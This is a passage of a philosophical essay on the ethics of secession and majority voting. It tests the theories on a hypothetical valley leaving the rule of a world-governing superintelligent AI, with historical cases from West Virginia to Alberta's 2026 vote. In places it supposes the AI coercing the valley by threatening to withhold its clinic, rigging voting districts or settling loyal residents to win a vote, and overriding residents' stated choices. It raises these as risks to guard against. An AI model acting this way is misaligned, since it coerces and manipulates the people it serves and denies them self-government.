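Few philosophers seem to have answered this argument in print. An archived copy of the Aalborg University record of Angell and Huseby's article, from April 2024, shows one citation in the Scopus database. Weltman, in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, counts the article among "associationist" theories, which let any group secede if it wishes, within a few limits. He argues instead that a group has a right to secede only if its secession would make the world more just. This rules out secession by wealthy people who want to cut their taxes, and so presumably by Amazonia. His theory sets no minimum group size, but a hermit's secession would rarely make the world more just, and Weltman concedes that a right that disappears whenever using it would do no good is a right only in a "rather trivial" sense.

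Plebiscitary theorists might also reply that a polity's job is to settle disputes among its members, so a woman with no fellow members has avoided the test of capacity without passing it. But Angell and Huseby define a polity as a sovereign unit with jurisdiction over a territory, and see no reason in principle why one person couldn't make the rules there, within limits set by the rights of visitors and outsiders. They suggest that a one-person state has an easier job than a small group, which needs institutions to judge between people who disagree about justice.

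They seem right that nobody's rights suffer merely because the hermit has no courts. But she will still have disputes with outsiders, such as a quarrel with a neighbour over a stream, and in each one she will be both the government and a party. Existing states are in the same position when they quarrel over a river, since they have no common judge. The main difference is that there are only about two hundred states, with diplomats and some practice at arbitration, while a world of sovereign households would have a border between every pair of neighbours. The objection therefore gets stronger as more people secede, from weak for one hermit to strong for a hundred million.

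Children are a harder problem. If the hermit has a baby, the baby has a right to schooling and health care that its mother can't waive, so her state may no longer pass the test once the baby is born. Angell and Huseby would keep such a state going by admitting educated adults, but then other countries would always have to raise its citizens. The hermit was competent to refuse treatment when she left, but if she has a stroke in old age and loses her judgment, her state loses its only official just when its only citizen most needs a government. A larger state could look after her. When she dies, her state ends unless somebody moves in. So a hermit may have a good claim to be left alone for as long as she is competent, but a weaker claim to found a country.

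Another possible reply is that people depend on one another. If the duty to rescue people in peril requires supporting a legitimate state, as Wellman thinks, a hermit who withdraws neglects that duty, and her neighbours become a little less secure. Altman and Wellman's test requires a claimant to respect outsiders' human rights as well as protect its own members. Angell and Huseby accept that this involves positive duties, but they set those duties aside to concentrate on what the hermit owes herself, which looks like the largest gap in their argument. She could meet her duties to others by paying her share towards their protection, much as citizens who live abroad may still owe taxes at home. Those duties don't clearly require her to obey the state's laws in her own home, except where infectious disease is concerned, since her right to refuse treatment doesn't cover illnesses she could pass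 on.

Finally, they could just add a minimum size to the theory. This would be arbitrary without a reason behind it, and the usual reason is that a state full of holes can't keep the peace. One hole hardly matters, so the argument supports a limit on the number of exits and says little about the size of each. Somebody would then have to decide who goes first, and the last person in the queue would have no right at all. (Location can matter more than size. One condition that Maguire lists from the literature is that a new state must not take land which the old one needs for its defence.)

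### If an AI could serve a unit of any size

Angell and Huseby had human doctors, teachers and armies in mind, so extending their argument to a superintelligence is a speculative inference. Suppose the AI could provide health care, schooling and defence at almost no cost, and would serve one house as well as a nation. Under the reasoning about Baarle, voluntary outside help counts towards capacity, so Aran would meet even the highest standard. The hermit would no longer have to waive health care, and a couple with young children could secede too.

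The other half of the test would be just as easy to pass, since no departure could leave a superintelligence unable to protect the people who stayed. An AI might also act as the common judge for any number of one-person territories, which would weaken the best argument against having so many. Capacity would no longer distinguish a nation from a single person, so a plebiscitary theorist would have to let both secede or find another reason to refuse the individual.

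She could tighten the test by requiring each unit to protect its members with its own resources. But hardly any country makes all its own medicines, and no human country could defend itself against a superintelligence, so a test that required both would exclude nations as well as the hermit. As a compromise, she could ask whether a unit could have managed in an ordinary world of human states. Catalonia would pass, Aran would be a borderline case, and the valley of 1,000 adults would probably fail unless it were rich or had allies. This would bring back a limit on size without its original justification, because the capacity test was meant to keep people's rights safe after a secession, and the AI would do that in a unit of any size.

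A better reason to care what a unit can do for itself is that a sole supplier can coerce it. Amazonia can buy from many sellers, and if a hospital in Zurich treats its citizens badly, Bezos can send them to Tokyo. A seceding valley that gets its medicine, teachers and defence from the AI has only one supplier, which is also the government it meant to leave. Suppose the valley passes a law the AI dislikes, and the AI threatens to close the clinic unless the valley repeals the law. If people will die without the clinic, the threat works as well as a rule backed by police, even though the AI has made no rule for the valley. It's doubtful, then, that the valley has left the AI's jurisdiction, although it has formally seceded.

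Angell and Huseby's account gives the valley little protection here. They treat a blockade as a wrong, but they assume that aid is voluntary and leave open whether anyone has a duty to provide it. On that basis, the AI could stop helping without wronging anybody. The valley would then lose its capacity, and apparently its right to independence too, so the AI would in effect decide each month whether the right existed. To avoid this, either the AI would have to owe the valley its services or the valley would have to be able to survive without them.

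Some services would tie a unit to the AI more tightly than others. Medicine would create a weaker tie, since people can stockpile it and adults can refuse it. Schooling is more delicate, because whoever teaches the valley's children will influence whether they want to remain independent. Defence is probably the worst, since an AI that guards a valley needs sensors and weapons around it, and could use them to enforce anything. The argument about unjust outsiders helps somewhat with defence. If a unit's right to secede doesn't depend on its ability to repel an attack, the valley needn't accept the AI's protection to qualify, though it might be foolish to refuse it.

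Size matters again here, because larger groups can more easily refuse. A country of several million could keep its own medical schools, so if the AI withdrew, its people would still have some medicine, though it would be worse. The valley might keep a nurse and a schoolteacher. A hermit can't make antibiotics, but she had already agreed to go without them, so the AI would have almost nothing to threaten her with. The most exposed unit might be a couple with a sick child. A unit's size is therefore only a rough guide to whether it could stand up to its supplier, which also depends on what its members need and what they could bear to lose.

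The AI could also change the answer over time without doing anything that looks unjust. If it ran the valley's clinic perfectly for forty years before the vote, nobody there would have trained as a doctor. Altman and Wellman's rule about colonies covers an empire that withholds what a people needs to govern itself, but it isn't clear that the rule covers an empire so helpful that the people never learned how.

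## How a vote to secede binds those who voted against it

A resident who leaves with only her own house overrules nobody, but the 620 who want to take the valley out of the AI's jurisdiction would bring 380 unwilling neighbours with them. A majority can bind only the members of a group that ought to decide together, and even after losing a fair vote, the 380 may deny that the valley is such a group.

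### Who gets to vote

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings argued in 1956 that the people can't decide their own borders "until someone decides who are the people", however reasonable it sounds to let them. Another vote can't settle who the people are, because somebody has to choose who takes part in that one as well.

Spooner had raised the same difficulty about counting majorities. It also arises on a smaller scale in the valley, because the West district votes to stay by 80 to 20.

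Even if everyone agrees on the area, somebody has to decide who in it may vote. In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, a 1998 agreement limited the votes on independence mainly to people with long-standing ties to the islands, so that recent arrivals from France could not outvote the indigenous Kanak. Independence lost with 43 per cent in 2018 and 47 per cent in 2020. The independence parties boycotted the third vote, in 2021, when turnout fell to about 44 per cent and nearly 97 per cent of those who voted chose to stay French. A superintelligence that allocated housing could win the valley's vote by first moving in 300 people who were content with its rule, so the valley would need a residence rule that predates the dispute.

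### Repeating the vote in smaller areas

Harry Beran, the consent theorist, believed he could answer Jennings. In 1984 he proposed that the separatists choose the area where the vote is held. In his example they choose North Wysteria, part of an imaginary country called Wysteria. If North Wysteria votes to leave, any area within it may then vote on leaving North Wysteria, and may rejoin the rest of Wysteria.

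According to Graíño Ferrer and Kühn's *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, by 1998 he had come to hold that when a community and a larger one containing it disagree about borders, the smaller one should always prevail. He argued that repeated majority votes always give a definite result and maximize the number of people who live in political associations that they and their fellow members want. Webb treats this as the main goal of a plebiscitary theory.

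Graíño Ferrer and Kühn think that Jennings still has a point, because every vote, however small the area, needs a boundary that no vote has drawn. They are right, but Beran's procedure reduces the problem more than they acknowledge. If every area may vote in turn, it matters little where the separatists first draw the boundary, since any community they wrongly include can vote itself out. The difficulty then lies in the boundary of the smallest area entitled to a vote, because a minority inside it cannot vote itself out.

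Beran did not think every successful vote should lead to secession. Besides his conditions about viability and enclaves, in 1984 he denied the right to secede to any group that refuses to let its own minorities secede, and to any group that wants to exploit or oppress people who can't secede in turn, perhaps because they live too far apart. He also thought a state could keep an area that was culturally, economically or militarily essential to it, or one that held a disproportionate share of its resources. Angell and Huseby observe that such fairness conditions require more than political capacity. In the valley, the 620 would lose their claim if they refused to let the South and West districts vote. The conditions about essential areas would rarely give the AI grounds to refuse secession, since a superintelligence that governs the planet would hardly need one valley.

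Beran apparently relaxed the rule against enclaves later. He wrote in 1998 that many Serbian communities in Croatia and Bosnia would have joined Serbia if Yugoslavia had broken up by his method. He also accepted that some states might contain both independent microstates and pockets of other states' territory.

Separatists tend to accept the first half of Beran's procedure more readily than the second. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn discuss Tabarnia, a region invented by Catalans opposed to independence and made up of Barcelona, its outskirts and Tarragona. Its supporters copied the separatists' case, claiming a democratic right to decide and complaining that the rest of Catalonia took their money. Catalan separatists do recognize Aran's right to choose, but Graíño Ferrer and Kühn suspect this is partly to avoid a charge of inconsistency. They think the real test is whether separatists would let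 Barcelona stay in Spain merely because its residents wanted to.

They also doubt that neighbours are the right people to decide together. People mostly choose a home for work, family or price, and come to associate with whoever lives nearby. If each neighbourhood might become a separate political unit, people moving house would have to think about which country they were joining, and some might decide not to move.

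Anthony Birch, a political scientist, replied to Beran in the same journal in 1984. He thought Beran made secession far too easy to justify, and proposed four grounds instead. A region could leave if the state had included it by force and its people had never fully consented, if the government had seriously failed to protect their basic rights or security, if the democratic system had failed to safeguard the region's legitimate interests, or if the government had broken a bargain meant to protect the region from being outvoted. On this view, losing a fair vote gives nobody a right to secede.

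Birch's conditions partly answer Jennings, because a region that a state took by force usually had a boundary beforehand. They do less for dissenters, since some people in an annexed region may be happy with the new government. Birch's first ground could also apply very widely under a superintelligence. If the AI took over the world without asking, and the valley's people never accepted its rule, they might have a case even though it has governed them well since, and so might every other region on Earth.

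### Counting the people who lose

Suppose the valley has four districts. In North, 320 of 400 adults want to leave, as do 210 of 300 in East, 70 of 200 in South, and 20 of 100 in West. East includes a hamlet of 60 adults, 55 of whom want to stay. The number of people who end up under a government they voted against depends on how voters are grouped.

| Arrangement | Who leaves | People governed against their wish |
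| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may leave | Nobody | 620 |
| One vote in the whole valley | All 1,000 | 380 |
| A separate vote in each district | North and East (700) | 260 |
| District votes, then a vote in the hamlet | North, and East without the hamlet (640) | 210 |

When each district votes separately, the 260 overruled voters are 80 stayers in North, 90 stayers in East, 70 leavers in South and 20 leavers in West. If the hamlet in East then votes separately to stay, it overrules its 5 leavers and the rest of East overrules 35 stayers, so the number overruled in East falls from 90 to 40.

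A majority vote in a unit with *L* leavers and *S* stayers overrules the smaller group, which has min(*L*, *S*) people. The total number of people overruled across the whole map is the sum of min(*L*, *S*) over all its units.

Splitting a unit never raises this total. Suppose the unit as a whole votes to leave, which overrules all its stayers. After a split, each part overrules only its smaller group, which can't be larger than its number of stayers, so the parts together overrule no more people than the whole did. The same reasoning applies if the unit votes to stay. If both parts vote the same way as the whole, the total doesn't change. If one part votes the other way, the total falls by that part's margin. The hamlet's margin is 55 minus 5, so splitting it off lowers the total by 50. Splitting the unit all the way down to single persons would bring the total to zero.

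This is a good argument for Beran's method if the aim is to leave as few people as possible under a government they voted against. Refusing every exit does worst here, since it overrules 240 more people than a single valley vote.

### What the total leaves out

The total covers only two options, the AI's government and the valley's. The resident who wants to leave on her own wants neither, but she voted with the 620, so she counts as satisfied whenever her district leaves. A mild preference also counts as much as a conviction central to someone's life.

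Boundaries can also decide the result. Splitting a unit can't raise the number of people overruled, but redrawing the map can. If North merged with South, and East with West, 390 of the 600 adults in the first district and 230 of the 400 in the second would want to leave. The whole valley would leave, and 380 people would again be overruled. If the locations of the houses allowed it, a mapmaker who favoured the AI could draw one district of 250 adults who all wanted to leave, then divide the remaining 370 leavers and 380 stayers into three districts of 250, each with a narrow majority for staying. Three-quarters of the valley's adults would then stay, although 62 per cent had voted to leave.

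A superintelligence should not draw the boundaries of the voting area, because it might predict each household's vote almost perfectly, whereas human mapmakers have to guess. Boundaries that existed before anybody thought of seceding would be harder to rig. Alternatively, residents could propose areas by petition, as Beran lets separatists do, although they would also choose boundaries that suited them.

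A border that overrules few people may still cause practical problems. Suppose the hamlet contains the pumping station that supplies North's water. Letting the hamlet stay in the existing state saves 50 people from being overruled but puts a border between 400 adults and their water. Beran's condition about essential areas protects only the existing state, so a new state would need a similar protection. That protection would give new states an excuse to keep unwilling communities. An agreement to keep the water running would be better, if both sides could trust it.

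Many people also want to leave only if enough others do. Suppose 100 of North's leavers want to go only if at least 700 adults go, because they think a smaller country couldn't support a hospital. After the district votes, exactly 700 leave, so these 100 get what they want. When the hamlet votes to stay, the number falls to 640, and all 100 would rather have stayed. North still has a majority for leaving, by 220 to 180, so 180 people there are governed against their wish. This brings the total governed against their wish to 310, instead of the 210 in the table, which is worse than the 260 before the last split.

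If North had 121 such people instead of 100, it would favor staying by 201 to 199 after the hamlet's vote. If North voted again and stayed, only 240 adults in East would be left outside, and some of them might give up too. The order of the votes therefore matters, and people voting early can't know what country they are voting for. A final vote on the completed map would help, though it could undo a secession that most people wanted in some form.

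### Requiring two-thirds

Secession rules sometimes require more than a simple majority. If the valley required two-thirds, the 620 votes to leave (62 per cent) would not be enough, and all 1,000 adults would stay. The 380 who voted to stay would in effect have a veto, and 620 people would live under a government they voted against. The requirement would make no difference if the districts voted separately, because 80 per cent in North and 70 per cent in East favour leaving.

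The rule about splitting also fails when leaving requires a two-thirds vote. If East votes as a whole, 210 of its 300 adults vote to leave, so the vote passes and overrules 90 stayers. Suppose officials instead divide East into two halves of 150 adults, with 120 leavers in one and 90 in the other. The first half leaves and overrules 30 stayers. In the second half, only 60 per cent vote to leave, so it has to stay, and 90 leavers are overruled. Splitting East raises the number of people overruled from 90 to 120.

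Nevis, the smaller island of the Caribbean state of St Kitts and Nevis, had almost exactly the valley's result in 1998, when its voters backed independence by 2,427 to 1,498, or 61.8 per cent. The constitution required two-thirds, so Nevis stayed. In 2006 the European Union insisted on a lower threshold, 55 per cent, for Montenegro to leave its union with Serbia, and 55.5 per cent voted for independence.

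The usual case for a high threshold, such as two-thirds, is that secession is hard to undo, whereas a region that votes to stay can vote again later, so a temporary majority shouldn't be able to force a permanent change. But a high threshold also favours whatever arrangement already exists, even if nobody ever voted for it. Under a sole world authority, staying may be harder to undo than leaving. A valley that left and regretted it could presumably ask the AI to take it back, while a valley that stayed might never get another vote. If so, the two-thirds requirement should apply to staying. Requiring two simple majorities a few years apart might be a better safeguard against temporary opinion, provided the authority couldn't cancel the second vote.

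### Partitions that followed a vote

West Virginia exists because part of Virginia refused to secede with the rest of the state. A Virginia convention voted to leave the United States in April 1861, and voters ratified the decision by a wide margin in May. From incomplete returns, historians estimate that the counties that later became West Virginia voted against secession by roughly 34,700 to 19,100. In October, voters in the region approved a separate state by 18,408 to 781. That margin overstates support for the new state, because only about a third as many people voted as in May. Union troops held much of the area, and most supporters of the Confederacy stayed away.

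West Virginia entered the Union in 1863 with many counties where most voters had wanted to leave the Union with Virginia. If those counties had voted separately and freely, they could have stayed with Virginia, as the hamlet stays with the AI. The US Constitution requires a state to consent to its own division. A pro-Union government, set up in the north-west and claiming to represent all of Virginia, gave that consent, so it came largely from people who wanted the partition. Two more counties joined after votes held in wartime. Virginia later challenged those votes as unfair, and in 1871 the US Supreme Court refused to question the certificate of the governor who had approved them.

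Switzerland had come much closer to Beran's procedure before he published it. The Jura was a mostly French-speaking, partly Catholic region of the largely German-speaking canton of Bern. Under constitutional rules that Bern adopted in 1970, the whole region would vote first. Any district that disagreed with the result could then vote on staying with Bern, and after that, communes along the new border could choose a side.

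On 23 June 1974 the Jura's seven districts voted for a new canton by 36,802 to 34,057. The majority came from three northern districts. In the other four, including German-speaking Laufen, most voters opposed it.

| District | For a new canton | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delémont | 11,070 | 2,948 |
| Porrentruy | 9,603 | 4,566 |
| Franches-Montagnes | 3,573 | 1,058 |
| Moutier | 7,069 | 9,330 |
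| Courtelary | 3,123 | 10,260 |
| La Neuveville | 931 | 1,776 |
| Laufen | 1,433 | 4,119 |

If the vote to leave Bern had bound all seven districts, it would have overruled 34,057 voters. If each district had followed its own majority in that vote, 21,128 would have been overruled. In March 1975 the three southern districts, Moutier, Courtelary and La Neuveville, voted to stay with Bern, and that September eight communes in the Moutier district voted to join the Jura. The canton of Jura was created in 1979. Laufen later left Bern for the canton of Basel-Landschaft.

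The separatists regarded this as the dismemberment of their homeland. Many who voted yes in 1974 wanted a canton of seven districts but got about half the region. Many in the south who wanted to join them became a minority in Bern. The yes voters were like the valley's residents who will leave only if enough others do, except that nobody asked them whether they still wanted the smaller canton before it was created.

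The town of Moutier shows how long a border can stay in dispute. It remained with Bern in the 1970s, then voted in 2017 to join the canton of Jura, by 2,067 to 1,930. Officials annulled that vote, partly because of doubts about whether some of the voters really lived there, which was Jennings's problem on the scale of a small town. In 2021 Moutier voted to join again, by 2,114 to 1,740, and it moved to Jura on 1 January 2026. Counted the same way as in the valley, nearly half a century of dispute left 374 fewer people on the wrong side of the border. That count understates what the move meant to many residents, but 1,740 voters still ended up in a canton they had rejected.

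In the Comoros, the question of whether the islands should decide together or separately arose after the vote. The four islands, off East Africa, voted on independence from France in December 1974, and about 95 per cent were in favour. Nearly all the opposition came from one island, Mayotte, where voters rejected independence by roughly 8,800 to 5,100. The following July, the French parliament required each island to approve the new constitution separately. The Comorian government responded by declaring independence for all four. France accepted independence for the other three islands, and in February 1976 Mayotte voted by more than 99 per cent to remain French.

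By the measure used for the valley, separate votes were an improvement, since they overruled about 5,200 people and a single vote would have overruled around 8,850. The UN General Assembly nevertheless condemned the vote in Mayotte and insisted on the unity of the Comoros, following the principle that a colony becomes independent within its existing borders. The principle is crude, but it stops a departing ruler from choosing which parts to keep. France decided to count the islands separately after seeing how each had voted, whereas Bern had fixed its rules four years before anyone voted. An AI that let the valley leave might also support a separate vote in the hamlet with the pumping station in order to keep the station.

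### Quebec, the Cree and the Supreme Court

Quebec voted on sovereignty on 30 October 1995, and the No side won by 2,362,648 to 2,308,360. Six days earlier the James Bay Cree, an Indigenous people whose traditional territory covers much of northern Quebec, had held their own referendum. The question was whether they consented, as a people, to Quebec separating them and their territory from Canada if Quebec voted Yes. About 96 per cent said no. The Inuit of northern Quebec voted much the same way.

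The Cree were a tiny part of Quebec's electorate, so their votes could change the result of Quebec's referendum only if it was very close, but in their own referendum they could refuse as a people. The Quebec government held that an independent Quebec would keep its existing borders, while opponents of separation answered that if Canada was divisible, so was Quebec. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn cite a bill that Stephen Harper, later Canada's prime minister, introduced in Parliament but that never became law. It would have allowed an extra question in a future Quebec referendum, asking voters whether their community should separate from Quebec and remain in Canada if Quebec left.

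In 1998, at the federal government's request, the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. It found no such right in the constitution. International law did not give Quebec one either, since it was neither a colony nor a people under foreign domination, and its people were not shut out of government. But if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The Court derived this duty from the constitutional principles of federalism, democracy, the rule of law and respect for minorities.

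Under the Court's answer, a Yes vote starts negotiations that must consider the dissenters' interests, and it doesn't by itself take anybody out of the country. The judges did not think Canada could be neatly separated along Quebec's existing provincial boundaries. They acknowledged the concerns of Indigenous peoples but did not decide whether those peoples could block a secession, because they had already ruled that Quebec could not secede unilaterally.

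The Court also did not say how large a clear majority is, leaving that to politicians. Under the Clarity Act of 2000, the federal House of Commons decides whether the question and the majority were clear enough, and negotiations must cover borders, Indigenous claims and minority rights. Quebec answered with its own law, which treats half the valid votes plus one as enough, so each side had assigned the decision to an institution it controlled.

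A duty to negotiate would help the valley less than it would have helped Quebec. Canada and a seceding Quebec would each have had something the other wanted, and either could have appealed to opinion abroad. A sole world authority could prolong negotiations with the valley's 1,000 adults for as long as it liked. The duty would therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the parties don't agree by then.

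### Alberta in 2026

On 19 October 2026, Albertans chose between remaining a province of Canada and having the government "commence the legal process" for a binding referendum on separation (Elections Alberta, *Unofficial Results*, 2026). They did not vote on separation itself. *Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) reports that 1,556,316 people, or 74.9 per cent, voted to remain and 520,233 voted for the legal process, with a turnout of 70.4 per cent.

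First Nations, the Indigenous peoples who made treaties with the Crown in the area before Alberta became a province, had gone to court well before the vote. Mitch Sylvestre, a separatist, had proposed a referendum on independence under a provincial law that lets citizens force one by petition. On 5 December 2025 Justice Colin Feasby found that the proposal contravened the treaties. According to Siksika Nation (2026), one of the First Nations in the case, he reasoned that an independent Alberta would not be a party to the treaties and that a new international border would cut across treaty territories and some nations' traditional lands. Fasken's *Secession Referendum Halted* (2026) reports that he also found a conflict with the Charter of Rights.

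The day before the ruling, according to JFK Law's *Treaty Rights and Alberta Separatism*, the provincial government introduced a bill removing the requirement that petitions respect those constitutional rights, and the bill became law on 11 December. Sylvestre applied again, and the chief electoral officer approved a second petition in January 2026.

Several First Nations challenged the approval, and on 13 May Justice Shaina Leonard set it aside for three reasons (Bankes 2026). The chief electoral officer had misread the transitional rules in the new law, he should have rejected the petition given Feasby's decision, and the Crown had failed in its duty to consult First Nations. The government's side argued that a petition was merely political and its effects hypothetical. Leonard disagreed because approval set off compulsory steps that could end in a binding referendum, so the Crown had to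 consult First Nations at the start, while the result was still uncertain.

In June the Court of Appeal let officials count the signatures but allowed nothing further until it had heard the appeal. Miller, a lawyer writing about the decision, explains that a full stay might have led to a referendum before the appeal was decided, and that the judge thought the non-binding October vote would prevent further harm to Sylvestre's side. The petition needed 177,732 signatures, and in July Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026) declared it successful. It went no further before October. The October vote hasn't ended the case. Hunt (2026) reports in *‘We think there were errors made in law’* that Premier Danielle Smith said afterwards that the province would go ahead with its appeal over the duty to consult.

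Daveberta's *Six takeaways from Alberta's Referendum* (2026), using unofficial counts, found majorities for the legal process in only two electoral districts, with 50.9 and 50.3 per cent of the vote. Letting those districts go their own way would have reduced the number of people overruled by only a few hundred, because the reduction cannot exceed the margin by which a district disagrees with the whole. Repeated votes help most where the opposing sides live in different places, and Alberta's separatists were a minority in most places.

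First Nations voters were much more concentrated. Appel's *Indigenous communities voted disproportionately in referendum to remain in Canada* reports figures compiled by Matthew Wildcat of the University of Alberta, who found 11,004 votes to remain and 324 for the legal process at polling stations on or near reserves. Wildcat thinks that more than twice as many Indigenous people voted elsewhere, and the figures leave them out. The Cardston-Siksika district voted to remain by 10,146 to 7,734, and 2,744 of the remain votes came from the Siksika and Blood Tribe polling stations. Without those votes, the separatist side would have narrowly won the district.

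Wildcat calls this result a consensus, in a sense he takes from Cree political tradition. An overwhelming view emerges, and those who disagree go along with it without having to change their minds. Outvoted people are still bound, but by a much larger majority than 62 per cent. In the valley, only the hamlet comes close to such a consensus, with 55 of its 60 adults wanting to stay.

The First Nations did not need to win a vote to be heard, because they relied on treaties that a majority of Albertans could not cancel. CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, notes that even under the province's Referendum Act, where a simple majority binds the government, the government need not carry out a result that would breach the constitutional provisions protecting treaty rights. The duty to consult is weaker than a veto, since it obliges the Crown to listen and, where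 necessary, to accommodate. It worked in Alberta because the province could rewrite its own petition law but could not rewrite the constitution alone or choose its senior judges, whom the federal government appoints. (Another of the ten questions in October asked whether provinces should select them.)

The AI might similarly have promised a community in the valley that nobody will build on the community's burial ground. If the 620 take that land out of the AI's jurisdiction, the AI can no longer enforce the promise there, and the new government never made it. The community could reasonably insist that the 620 take over the promise before they leave. If they later broke it, only the AI whose rule they had left could make them keep it.

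## Letting each resident choose a government

If the valley votes to leave, the 380 leave with it, and smaller voting areas only reduce the number of people in their position. This assumes that everyone who lives in a place must belong to the same government. Without that assumption, the border could move and each resident could still choose whether to become a citizen of the valley or stay with the AI. States have often granted a narrow version of this choice when territory passed from one state to another, and a few writers wanted to extend it to schools, taxes and most of the law.

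### Choosing a nationality when the border moves

The *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* ended the war between Mexico and the United States in 1848 and transferred a huge area, including California and New Mexico, to the United States. Mexicans living there could stay or move to Mexico at any time, and they could keep their property or sell it and take the money untaxed. Those who stayed had a year to choose between Mexican and American citizenship. Anyone still there after a year who had not chosen counted as having chosen to become American.

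An archived Wikipedia article, also titled *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*, reports that over 90 per cent chose American citizenship. Because silence counted as choosing it, that figure probably includes many people who never made a choice. Those who became American had to wait for full rights until Congress judged the time proper, and according to the article, the United States often failed to honour their property rights. The treaty gave the region's independent Indigenous peoples no choice and placed them under the "exclusive control" of the American government.

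Some people kept their Mexican citizenship and stayed in New Mexico. They could claim Mexico's protection, and Mexico had to take them back if they returned, but American courts still decided who owned their land. An option of this kind determines a person's citizenship but not which government rules where she lives.

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles included several option clauses. The one for Poland appears, with notes on its history, in *Section VIII.—Poland (Art. 87 to 93)*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Germans living in territory that went to Poland automatically became Polish, except that anyone who had arrived after 1 January 1908 needed Poland's permission. Those over 18 then had two years to opt for German nationality, and Poles living in Germany had a matching right to opt for Poland. A husband's choice covered his wife, who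 could not choose for herself.

In the draft of May 1919, people who opted for Germany "must" move there within twelve months. The final text changed this to "may", but the clause for territory that went to Belgium, which HistoryCentral reproduces, kept "must". Under both clauses they could keep their land, so a farmer in the Belgian territory could remain German and keep his farm, but not live on it.

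The weaker word protected people less than it seemed to. Poland and Germany disagreed for years about what the clause allowed, and in August 1924 they signed a convention that set dates for many of the optants to leave. Thousands of Germans had to leave Poland in 1925. Opting could have other disadvantages too. Records of a dispute from the period, published by the International Court of Justice, include the argument that Germans who opted for Germany could no longer petition the League of Nations as members of a Polish minority, because they were no longer Polish nationals.

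Letting residents choose a nationality leaves much else to settle, as Upper Silesia shows. The new border divided an industrial region, cutting factories off from their electricity, miners from their mines and one village from its cemetery. The Versailles clause on nationality had ten short paragraphs, while the German-Polish convention of 1922, which kept the region functioning for the next fifteen years and also covered nationality and minority rights, had 606 articles. Residents could take complaints about their treatment as a minority to a special office, then to a mixed commission and finally to the League. The Office of the Historian judges that the arrangements worked reasonably well.

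### The 1999 articles

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers that drafts rules for the UN, tried to turn this practice into general principles. The resulting text, the United Nations' *Nationality of Natural Persons in relation to the Succession of States* (1999), isn't a binding treaty. Its basic rule is that everyone who held the old state's nationality has a right to the nationality of at least one of the states involved. Unless they choose otherwise, people normally get the nationality of the state that takes over the place where they live.

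The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Nationality of Natural Persons in relation to the Succession of States* (1999) says that respect for the individual's will has become "paramount", but that a person's consent is not required for every new nationality. The Commission mainly wanted to offer a choice of nationality to people with ties to more than one of the states involved, and to people who would otherwise become stateless. Most legal writers think this right of option exists only where a treaty creates it, but a few derive it from self-determination.

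Some of the 380 could have a weaker right to refuse the new state's citizenship than if the AI had given the valley to a neighbour. When one state hands territory to another, the articles let everyone who lives there choose between the two nationalities. When a territory secedes, they give that choice only to people who qualify for both, for instance through a legal connection with a part of the old state that isn't leaving. A woman who has always lived in the valley and has no such tie elsewhere would become a citizen of the new state without being asked. States can be more generous. In 1993 Slovakia let any former Czechoslovak citizen opt for Slovak citizenship, wherever they lived.

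The articles also ask for a "reasonable" time to choose. Past treaties allowed from three months, when Spain returned Ifni to Morocco, to two years, at Versailles. A change of government doesn't by itself affect anyone's status as a resident, but the Commission expressly treated whether someone who takes the other state's nationality may stay as a separate question. For most of the 380, that would be the important question. If they kept their membership of the AI's jurisdiction and the valley then told them to leave, they would be no better off than emigrants.

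### British, Irish or both

The Belfast Agreement of 10 April 1998 avoided this problem by settling citizenship before any border moved. It followed three decades of conflict over whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom or join Ireland. The territory's status depends on what a majority there wants, but the agreement recognises a birthright of the people of Northern Ireland to be accepted as Irish or British, or both, and to hold both citizenships whatever happens to the territory. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Citizenship Reform* quotes this clause, and the British and Irish governments repeated it in their treaty, whose text The Irish Times published.

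Unlike the older options, this one has no deadline, and nobody has to move or give up one citizenship to hold the other. The agreement (copy at CAIN, an archive on the conflict) also protects whichever side loses a future vote, because it requires the government that holds power in Northern Ireland to use it with "rigorous impartiality" towards everyone there.

Someone in Derry who takes Irish citizenship gains an Irish passport and the protection of a second state. She still pays British taxes, and Northern Ireland's police and courts still have authority over her. Her choice may not even remove the other membership. Emma DeSouza, who was born in Northern Ireland and regarded herself as only Irish, applied as an Irish citizen for her American husband to live with her there. The British government treated her as British too, and in 2019 a tribunal agreed that the law had made her a British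 citizen at birth, however she identified herself. She could have renounced that citizenship, but she objected to having to renounce something she had never claimed. (The government changed the relevant immigration rules the following year.)

The valley could copy most of this. Before the vote, the AI and the 620 could agree that every resident may belong to either jurisdiction or both and stay in her home whichever side wins. Both sides would give up very little. But the agreement would leave the 380 under the valley's police, courts and building rules, which may be what they were voting against.

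### Nations without territories

Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, two Austrian Social Democrats, wanted each person to choose who ran part of her daily life. They were writing about the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and others often lived in the same towns, so no border could separate them. Renner's *State and Nation* (1899) proposed what became known as the personality principle, and Bauer developed it in a 1907 book on the nationalities question. A nation would be an association of people, much like a church, whose members could live anywhere. Adults would declare their nationality in a register. Each nation's members would elect a council to run their schools and cultural institutions, and the council could tax them to fund these services.

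Under Renner and Bauer's plan, a Czech worker in Vienna, where Germans would always outvote Czechs, would gain a Czech school and a say in running it, and she would keep both if she moved. The state and its districts would still handle the army, police, economy and roads, so she and her German neighbour would work under the same factory laws. They thought that once each nation controlled its own schools, national quarrels would stop paralysing politics and workers of different nations could cooperate.

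Governments have tried parts of the idea. From 1905, Moravia put Czech and German voters on separate rolls, each electing its own deputies. A 1925 Estonian law let minorities elect councils to run their schools, and the German and Jewish minorities did so. In Moravia, nationalists accused families of registering with the wrong nation, and officials sometimes investigated which nation a child really belonged to. An AI that aims to satisfy residents' idealized values might second-guess a resident's choice in the same way if it predicted that she would be happier under a different government, so a register protects her choice only if the registrar has to accept what she says.

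### De Puydt's bureau

The Belgian writer Paul-Émile de Puydt had gone much further in 1860. His essay, available in translation at the Anarchist Library as *Panarchy*, drew little attention until Max Nettlau, a historian of anarchism, came across it. In an account at the Anarchy Archives, Nettlau describes his pleasure at finding a forgotten pioneer of an idea he already loved.

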